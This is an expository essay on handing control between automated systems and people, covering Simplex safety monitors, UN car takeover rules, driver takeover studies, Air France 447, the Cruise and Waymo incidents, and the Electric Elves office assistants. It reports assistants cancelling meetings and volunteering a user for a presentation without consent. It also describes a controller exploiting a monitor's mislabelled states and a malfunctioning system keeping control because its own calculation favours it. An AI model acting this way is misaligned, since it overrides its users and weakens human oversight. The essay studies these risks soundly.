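Auto GCAS has a favourable problem to solve because engineers understand well how an F-16 responds to its controls, the ground is an obvious limit, and software can pull up reliably. The backup only has to get the aircraft to a state from which the pilot, once conscious and alert, can carry on. It doesn't have to complete the mission or land.

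### When the model is wrong

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet, so the car can slow by only 3 metres per second every second and needs 150 metres to stop. If the monitor still uses the dry-road figure and switches at 75 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 21 metres per second, even though every part of the software worked as designed.

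Wang and colleagues address this with a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model and switches to a more robust backup when that gap is too large. They tested it in 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, each with a sudden physical failure. The monitor could detect the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 percent of the simulations. But the proofs assume that the engineers know in advance how large the departures can be, and that no sensor or actuator fails.

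A monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's state. Crenshaw worked with a laboratory fleet of model cars that sometimes collided because the camera system got their positions wrong. Her version of Simplex reported a measure of confidence with each position, so that other software could stop a car whose location was uncertain. In trials, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a related approach for autonomous systems, in which learned and safety-focused software work together to perceive the surroundings rather than to choose commands.

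### Tasks without equations

Crenshaw wrote that Simplex had been hard to use partly because it was unclear what kinds of problems it solves. Simplex needs a model that predicts what a command will do, a safety limit that someone can state in advance, and a backup that can keep the system within the limit. An AI system that runs an office usually has none of these. No equation predicts how a client will react to an email, people disagree about which emails are harmful, and no simple program can take over a negotiation halfway through.

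Parts of such a task may still qualify. Suppose an assistant may spend up to £500. A short program can add up its payments, including those still to clear, and refuse any that would take the total over the limit. The backup only has to leave the money where it is, which it can do. This is close to Sha's sorting program, since the check is simple and comes before the action takes effect. But the program would not detect that the assistant had paid for a flight and then stopped before booking the hotel.

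A safety requirement can be more complex than a numerical limit. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues describe a Simplex architecture that makes a system satisfy a formal specification, a requirement written in precise mathematical terms. Someone still has to write the specification, which would be hard for an instruction like "deal with my correspondence sensibly".

If engineers can't calculate the recoverable set, they can try to learn it from data. They start the backup from many different states, usually in a simulator, record whether it recovers, and train a neural network to predict the result for new states. The network can handle systems that are too complicated for the ellipsoid method, but testing it gives a weaker guarantee than a calculation would. If the backup recovers from all of 3,000 randomly chosen states that the network labels safe, the engineers can be 95 percent confident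 that it would fail from fewer than about one in a thousand such states. This failure rate corresponds to the probability $\delta$ in the definition of a safe handover state, but only as an average over the kinds of states they tested.

The complex controller determines which states occur. If it tends to take the machine into the few states the network has mislabelled, whether by accident or because it has learned to exploit them, the failure rate could be far higher than one in a thousand. The guarantee would then no longer hold for every possible controller, and that generality is the main attraction of Simplex when the controller is an AI system that people don't fully trust.

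Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by using a separate program to check what the network has learned. Yang and colleagues do a similar check on candidate barrier certificates found without a neural network. The optimisation tool that finds the candidates sometimes gives wrong answers, so they use a logic solver to look for any state that breaks the required conditions. This check doesn't depend on how the candidate was found, so in principle it could also apply to a function learned by a neural network. A certificate that passes covers every state in the model, however the complex controller behaves.

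But the check still needs a model, and the calculations quickly come to require a lot of computing power. Yang and colleagues cite systems with 10 state variables for the optimisation method and 30 for calculating reachable states while a machine runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as not yet feasible. It proposes combining a learned controller with a verified backup, using tests to set the monitor's thresholds and formal verification to supply its safety constraints. This is a reasonable plan for robots and vehicles, where engineers can at least build a simulator and define a crash.

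## Returning a moving vehicle to its driver or pilot

Engineers can't calculate a recoverable set for a human driver, because drivers differ from one another and each driver varies from minute to minute. Car regulators have instead settled on a procedure in which the car signals the driver to take over, keeps driving while it waits, checks that someone has taken control, and stops by itself if nobody has.

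The procedure is for *conditionally automated* cars, which drive themselves on certain roads. The person in the driver's seat may do something else while the car drives but must take over on request.

### The takeover request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 kilometres an hour. The version in force since January 2023 allows 130, but a car may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes by itself while making a safety stop.

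The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. For roadworks, missing lane markings or a system fault, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car suspends whatever else the driver was doing on its built-in displays. Within four seconds the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down but is normally not allowed to stop. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. This normally starts no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and the car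 should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder.

For a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour whose driver never responds, the shortest permitted sequence runs like this:

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The request begins | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | The warning escalates | 144 m |
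| 10 seconds | The car starts to brake | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | The car is at a standstill | 524 m |

The distances apply to a car that holds its speed until it brakes. By these figures, the car would have to issue a takeover request at least half a kilometre before a planned exit.

Drivers can take over by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. While a takeover request is active, they can also just take hold of the wheel, but the system must then confirm that they are attentive. It counts them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, if they are looking at the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed at driving.

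If a collision is imminent, the car may keep control until the danger has passed, and it may suppress a movement of the wheel or pedals that would itself cause a crash. The handover has to wait because the car is in a state that is safe for the automatic controller but perhaps not for the driver. After the car releases control, it must not switch on another system that steers or sets the speed continuously, presumably because a driver might think the car was still driving itself. But it may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver gets used to the task again.

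The car also checks that the driver is able to take over before a takeover is needed. It requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it immediately gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

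These intervals can add up to more than a minute. If a driver faints at 130 kilometres an hour and the manufacturer uses the longest checks that the regulation permits, the car might take 30 seconds to detect the problem, warn for 15, wait another 10 after the request and spend 9 braking. It would travel more than two kilometres in those 64 seconds with nobody able to take over. This is acceptable only because the automatic controller is still working. If the controller has failed, waiting that long would be unsafe, so the regulation allows an immediate stop.

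### What the newer rules change

Regulation 157 is a narrow rule for motorway-like roads. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved much broader rules, which also cover driverless cars. One of the two main texts, Regulation 185, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because a notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave too early a date for this text when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The other text is a global technical regulation, which each country has to turn into national law. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the rules up for amendment at the June meeting, which suggests that the older sequence will remain in use alongside the new rules.

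The new rules distinguish cars that rely on a *fallback user*, someone who must resume control when asked, from cars that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a company that sells vehicle security software, a car that relies on a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a safe stop.

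The bigger change is that a manufacturer has to prove all this works by presenting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the global regulation. The annexes still contain a few figures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of a May amendment, mentions a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback stop, the same as in Regulation 157.

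A manufacturer could now justify different handover times for different drivers. This is an advantage because a fixed ten seconds may be too short for a lorry driver who has been reading for an hour and needlessly long for someone who was watching the road. But an inspector can check ten seconds with a stopwatch, whereas checking a claim that drivers are ready depends on how well anyone understands how people take over.

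### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time across experimental conditions was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another visual task. They were quicker if the request came with a sound or vibration, if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, or if the situation was urgent. Takeover times also tended to vary more in conditions with slower averages, so the slowest drivers in those conditions were even slower than the average alone would suggest.

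Ten seconds is not always enough time for a driver to take back control. Many of the studies put the driver in front of an obstacle a few seconds away, which forces a quick reaction. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) instead measured how long 26 participants in a motorway simulator took to resume control when the car asked and there was no emergency ahead. The median time was 4.6 seconds when drivers had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest response, nearly 26 seconds, came from a driver who had only been monitoring.

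A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds without understanding the situation is more worrying than one that slow, because under Regulation 157 the car could have stopped before the slow driver responded. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, compared requests that came five and seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. With less warning, drivers decided sooner, but their reactions were generally worse. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign, so takeover time is a poor measure of whether the handover was safe.

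*Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to regain steady control of their lane position after the automation switched off. In some runs it switched off at regular intervals, and in others after the driver had been looking away from the road. Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds in both cases. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers well over a kilometre in that time. Regulation 157 lets the system deactivate as soon as the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, so the driver may still need most of that time to regain steady control.

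One reason for the delay lies in how people learn movements. Drivers don't work out how far to turn the wheel. They have learned how the car responds and rely on this without thinking, and while the automation is driving, the response can change. In a simple geometric model of a car, the sideways acceleration $a$ is

$$a=\frac{v^2\theta}{L},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the angle of the front wheels and $L$ is the distance between the front and rear axles. Someone who last steered at 15 metres per second and gets the car back at 30 will, in this model, produce four times the sideways acceleration with the same movement. (In a real car the tyres slip a little, so the factor is usually smaller.)

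In *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested this on a track. Twenty-two people drove a research car along a short course with a straight and a lane change, and after each run the car drove itself back to the start. Once the drivers knew the course, the researchers changed the steering ratio, which sets how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel, to imitate the effect of a different speed. On the next run, the drivers' steering differed significantly from their earlier runs. They needed several more runs to adapt, even though the researchers had told them about the change.

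The experiment was small. It took place on a closed course without traffic or distractions, which should have made the task easier. The drivers were awake, had their hands on the wheel, and knew what had changed. They would have passed every check in Regulation 157, but they still steered wrongly at first. The regulation permits manufacturers to reduce steering support gradually, which looks like a sensible response to this problem, but doesn't require them to.

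### The out-of-the-loop problem

Psychologists described a more general form of this difficulty long before cars could drive themselves. Someone who operates a machine by hand sees the effect of each action and adjusts the next one, which makes them part of a control loop. A person who only monitors an automatic system is outside that loop and tends to lose both the skill to do the task and awareness of its current state.

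Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the problem is so hard to avoid. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has little to do in normal conditions but has to step in during abnormal ones, when the job is hardest. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has been monitoring may have become a beginner again. The automation can also hide a fault. As long as it can compensate for a slow leak or a growing imbalance, the readings look normal, and the operator learns of the problem only when it no longer can.

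Bainbridge also observed that operators who controlled industrial plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. That is around a hundred times the ten seconds a driver may get. A chemical plant is slower and more complicated than a car on a motorway, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that a request and a tone are only a small part of a handover.

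In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) showed experimentally that people can lose awareness of a situation when they rely on automation. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. When the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and those with a poorer understanding of the situation did worse. Participants lost less awareness when they had made more of the decision themselves. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from making decisions to passively watching a program make them.

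Pilots' physical and mental flying skills don't always decline together. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If this holds more widely, checking whether someone's hands are in the right place tests the physical skills, which last better than the mental ones.

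A designer might respond by keeping people involved, for instance by making them steer for a few minutes every hour. This would probably help, but it loses some of the benefit of automation, and a driver who is allowed to read but has to keep stopping might switch the system off.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009*.

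The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near a line of storms. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and handed control to the crew. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

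Very little was physically wrong with the aircraft. It was close to level, its engines were working, and the left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The crew could have kept the pitch and thrust at suitable values and waited for the reading to recover. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

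The information they received made it harder to do so. The stall warning depended on measurements that the computers rejected when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. So the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the action that could have saved them. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the air met the wings.

A handover has to be safe for the crews an aircraft will really have, and some of those will be startled, tired or unfamiliar with hand-flying at high altitude. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and flown on safely, so the accident can be read as the result of one crew's mistakes. But the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained for this failure at cruising height. It also concluded that the safety assessment had relied on assumptions about crew behaviour that did not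 hold in this accident.

A record of height, speed, attitude and engine power when the autopilot disconnected would have shown an easily recoverable aircraft, but not what the two pilots believed. A handover is therefore safe only if the people taking over understand the situation. In practice, the aircraft would need to show the crew which reading had failed, which ones they could still trust and what to hold steady while they worked out the rest.

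The aircraft also couldn't stop automatically, as a car that loses its sensors can, because an aircraft has to keep flying.

### When stopping safely does the damage

The minimum risk manoeuvre is meant to end in a *minimal risk condition*, but the definition of that condition changed during 2020. In January, according to *Minimal risk condition* (2020) from BSI, the British standards body, it was a state in which the likelihood of a collision is as low as possible. By June it had become a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The first definition describes a result, and designers have to work out how to reach it. A car can use its wheel sensors to check whether it meets the second, but it would also meet that definition if it stopped on a railway crossing.

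A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous and takes it to include both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Under Regulation 157, the car should stop in the place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder, and otherwise in its own lane. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car can't move away until a person acts.

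An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the danger of a driverless vehicle moving again after it has stopped. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

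Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's 2024 report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the taxi's software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a collision of that kind. The woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise them as part of a person or keep track of them. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

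Pulling over is usually the right choice, because a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. In this case, the taxi had already stopped, then moved to reach a supposedly safer position. The manoeuvre did harm because its safety depended on a fact about the surroundings that the software had got wrong.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. That fixes this case, but staying put is no safer as a universal rule, because passengers need the car to move if it has stopped on a railway crossing or next to a fire. No fixed manoeuvre is safe in every situation, so the choice has to depend on the system's estimate of the car's situation, and a crash is good reason to doubt that estimate. A reasonable precaution would be to require a stationary car to have positive evidence that the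 space around and beneath it is clear before it moves again, and otherwise to wait for a person.

Regulators are moving towards conditional rules of this kind. In July 2026, China published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a car whose user doesn't take over should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop in its lane.

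The new UN rules are less prescriptive. According to a proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. This flexibility fits the evidence from San Francisco, provided that someone learns from bad choices about how and where to stop.

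The reporting rules may miss some unsafe stops. Manufacturers will have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed. In April 2026 the engineering association SAE pointed out the limits of this duty in a proposal to the drafting group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). On SAE's reading, a manufacturer need not report a car that stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define, or a conflict with other road users on the way to the stop. An accident as serious as the one in San Francisco would presumably become known in other ways. But if a car stopped just beyond a blind bend and nothing hit it, the stop would count as a success.

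### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

Waymo published an explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But in uncertain cases, a car may first send staff a request to confirm its choice. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

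Waiting was sensible for any one car, but the same rule can quickly fail for a fleet. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 15 seconds. They can handle 80 requests a minute, and on an ordinary day the cars send 40, so hardly any car waits. If the traffic lights go out and the cars send 120 requests a minute for ten minutes, the staff still answer only 80 a minute, and the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last one will stand at its junction for five minutes.

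The danger of a stopped car also depends on how many other cars are stopping nearby. Traffic can usually get round one car standing at a junction, but cars stopped at several neighbouring junctions may block the detours, hold up fire engines and keep other taxis from reaching a place to park. Testing a single car can't reveal this danger.

Engineers often estimate the risk to a fleet by assuming that its vehicles fail independently. If each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing help in a given minute, about one car will need help each minute on average, and even five at once would be rare. This assumption fails in a power cut, because every car meets the same problem in the same minute. A bad software update, a lost data connection or an order to suspend the service could also affect every car at once.

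Waymo resolved the situation by having its cars pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves. This approach plans the shutdown for the whole fleet and limits how many cars move or stop in one place at a time. The company also said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively at junctions where the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue of requests for human confirmation, but fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for people to catch a car's mistakes. Hiring enough staff for the worst hour of the year would keep this check, but a company will be reluctant to pay for it.

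Conditionally automated cars don't have to queue for someone to take over, because each has its own driver on board. If sudden fog makes every such car on a motorway request a takeover, a thousand drivers can respond at once. The cars whose drivers don't respond will still stop on the same foggy road within a minute of one another, each in the place its system rated safest without accounting for the other cars.

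## An office assistant that decides when to ask a person

A car can stop by itself if its driver ignores a takeover request, but an office assistant often has no such fallback, because doing nothing may leave other people waiting. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that about ten members of a research group used from June to December 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how the assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for research meetings. The assistants tracked people through calendars, computer activity and GPS receivers attached to handheld computers.

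The hardest decision the assistant faced often was whether someone would get to a meeting on time. If it did nothing, colleagues might be left waiting, but postponing the meeting needlessly disrupted everyone's day. The user usually knew the answer, but asking interrupted them, and they might be away from any device.

The first version learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for what to do and one for when to ask. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that when its rules called for asking, the assistant would wait indefinitely for a reply, while the other participants went to the meeting and heard nothing. The researchers then had the assistant act on its own rules if the user hadn't answered within five minutes.

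This led to some serious mistakes. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The unwanted presentation and the cancelled research meeting both happened after a time-out. The assistant had learned to leave these decisions to a person, but the time limit forced it to make them itself. The repeated postponements came instead from a correctly learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance they caused together.

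### Asking, waiting and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with *transfer-of-control strategies*. A strategy is a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. Each step either gives the decision to a person or the assistant, or changes arrangements with other people to allow more time. For example, an assistant might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and finally decide alone.

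The simplest strategy that involves a person is to ask, wait until time $T$, and then decide alone. Its expected utility, or average score, is

$$EU=\int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+\left(1-\int_0^T p(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T)-W(T)].$$

Here $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected qualities of the person's decision and the assistant's, and $W(t)$ is the harm from leaving the matter undecided until time $t$. The function $p(t)$ describes how likely the person is to reply at each moment. The first part of the formula covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where none does.

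Suppose the person's decision is worth 10, the assistant's is worth 6, and waiting a minute costs 1. The assistant can decide now or ask and wait one minute. To keep the sums simple, any reply arrives at the end of the minute. If the chance of a reply is 0.2, asking yields

$$0.2\times(10-1)+0.8\times(6-1)=5.8,$$

so the assistant should decide at once. If the chance is 0.5, asking yields 7, so it should ask. The two options are equally good when the chance is 0.25.

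If each further minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays at 0.5, the assistant faces the same choice every minute and should keep waiting. A reply takes two minutes on average, so waiting yields an average of $10-2=8$. Scerri and colleagues show that taking the decision back makes sense when waiting becomes more harmful over time or a reply becomes less likely. The early assistants were therefore sometimes right to wait, but they wrongly waited in the same way whether or not people were sitting in a meeting room.

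Postponing the meeting can change the assistant's best choice. Suppose the chance of a reply is only 0.2 a minute, but the assistant can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which reduces the value of the outcome by 2, and nobody minds waiting until the new time. The chance of a reply within those 15 minutes is $1-0.8^{15}$, or about 0.96. If the assistant postpones the meeting and decides alone only if no reply comes, the expected value is about 7.9, compared with 6 for deciding at once.

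Postponing a meeting helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time probably won't help if the person is very unlikely to answer, and it isn't needed if they answer quickly. Each postponement can also do more harm than the last, since people tolerate one delay more readily than three. The redesigned assistants could postpone the same meeting at most three times.

A general handover procedure has to plan for a successor who doesn't respond, and it should treat gaining time as an action with its own drawbacks. An aircraft that climbs before handing over control, or a payment system that extends a deadline, would be gaining time just as the assistant does when it postpones a meeting.

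### How the assistant chooses a strategy

The assistants chose their strategies with a *Markov decision process*, a model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward or cost of every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. The value of a state $s$ is

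$$V(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and the sum is the average value of the states that might follow. A computer finds the values by repeated calculation. The best action in every state then makes up a *policy*.

For a small case, take the earlier example with a 0.5 chance of a reply each minute, but let the second minute cost 3 because colleagues are already waiting. After two minutes the assistant must decide alone. The calculation starts at the end:

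- **After one minute without a reply:** deciding alone is worth 6, and waiting another minute is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times6-3=5$. The assistant should decide, so this state is worth 6.
- **At the start:** deciding alone is worth 6, and asking is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times6-1=7$. The assistant should ask.

The best strategy is therefore to ask, wait one minute and then decide alone.

The real model had about 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state recorded the time, the user's location, any reply and how often the assistant had postponed the meeting. Chalupsky and colleagues give one resulting policy. If the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, the assistant asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the start time, it waits, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

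The user's location mattered because it affected how soon a reply would come. Scerri and colleagues estimated an average of five minutes for someone at a workstation and an hour for someone with a handheld computer. With estimates like these, they calculated the following scores for a small meeting in which the user took an active part and a large one in which the user mainly listened:

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
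|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking a person and waiting indefinitely for an answer always scored below zero, −277 at best, because the model's penalty for waiting grew exponentially. No single strategy was best in every situation, but conditions for choosing a speaker varied so little that the researchers could replace the decision process with three lines of code. In a test on past records, the code and the decision process closed the bidding within a few hours of each other.

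### Results in the office

The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes on their own. They also chose the speaker for five of seven research presentations, while people chose the other two in unusual circumstances, such as a first visit by a guest. According to Scerri and colleagues, the redesigned assistants never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary.

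This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the system on their own group and had no comparison group. Even 700 similar meetings without a disaster would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that disasters happen in fewer than about one meeting in 230. That limit on the risk may be low enough for meetings, but not for an aircraft.

People also changed their behaviour to suit the software. Some arrived a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), looking back on the project in an article also called *Electric Elves*, wrote that they hadn't expected privacy and social norms to become research problems.

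There is some evidence that the approach applies beyond meetings. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers who differed in speed and quality. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. Their model also reproduced the general pattern of an earlier experiment with remotely operated robots, in which the more autonomous robots coped better when their operator neglected them. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) later applied transfer-of-control strategies to many uncrewed aircraft with only a few people to consult.

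### When the estimates favour the assistant

The method depends on good estimates of decision quality, reply times and the cost of delay. Suppose that, in the example with a 0.5 chance of a reply, the assistant rates its own decision at 9.5 when it is worth 6. It calculates that asking would yield 8.75, so it decides alone and gets 6, although asking would have yielded 7. Because it didn't ask, it may never learn what the person would have chosen.

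Small errors in the estimates made little difference at the settings used in the office. At other settings, a small change could alter the policy greatly, especially a change in the value of a meeting without the user. A designer applying the method to a new task would have to check again how much small errors matter.

Urgency can also discourage a system from handing control to a person. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, the assistant at first asked in more situations and then in fewer. At high penalties it decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, because a slow reply would have incurred too large a penalty. This may be the best available choice for a meeting, but by the same reasoning a more powerful system that has begun to malfunction would keep control in an emergency because its own calculation favours doing so.

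As a partial remedy, the researchers let users forbid certain actions or states regardless of their expected utility. Some users barred the assistant from moving meetings to lunchtime or from deciding alone in particular situations. The software worked backwards from each forbidden state and removed any action that might lead to it. Scerri and colleagues proved that an assistant starting from a state that passed this check would never break such a rule if the model was correct.

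The system should probably treat an order to hand over control the same way, obeying it without first comparing its own score with the person's. The calculation would still be useful when nobody has given an order and the system has to decide whether to ask for help.

The model has two further limits. It is built on the assumption that the user's answer is correct, which is reasonable when people decide whether to delay their own meeting but not when a startled pilot takes over an aircraft. It also covers only one decision at a time, although Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a person who is sent many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, as happened with Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut.

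### Learning when to defer

Later researchers have trained systems to recognise from data which cases to pass to a person. This is called *learning to defer*, and an influential early version came from Madras and colleagues in 2018. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\min_{f,r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(f(x),y)+r(x)\,(\ell(m(x),y)+c_{\text{ask}})\big].$$

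For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$, the model answers $f(x)$ and the expert answers $m(x)$. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad a wrong answer is, and $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the penalty for asking the expert. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the system asks the expert and 0 if it answers by itself. Training chooses $f$ and $r$ together, so the model can specialize in cases that the expert handles badly.

The best rule is to ask an expert when the expected savings from fewer errors exceed the cost of asking, which isn't always when the model is unsure. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $100 and asking costs $5. If the model is wrong 30 percent of the time on one kind of case and the expert 28 percent, asking prevents an average of $2 in errors, less than it costs. On an easier kind, where the model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the expert 2 percent, asking prevents $8 in errors and is worthwhile.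 In this example, the system should defer on the cases where it is more reliable, because the expert improves on it more there.

*PACT* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that assist people. In one version, the robot asks when its estimated probability that it should ask exceeds a threshold, which is how bad an interruption is divided by how bad a mistake is. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as an interruption, the robot asks whenever this probability is above 5 percent. Edwards and Schuster (2026) study the same choice in coding agents, which can ask for clarification or make an assumption when instructions are incomplete. In medicine, Machcha and colleagues (2025) test whether models decline to answer questions when they should.

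The 2026 objective and the rule in *PACT* both include a fixed penalty for asking but not the chance that nobody answers, so in this respect they are less complete than the 2002 model. Other researchers are working on parts of this gap. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have more cases than they can readily take on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) concerns language-model agents in a hierarchy, where an agent must judge when to escalate a problem.

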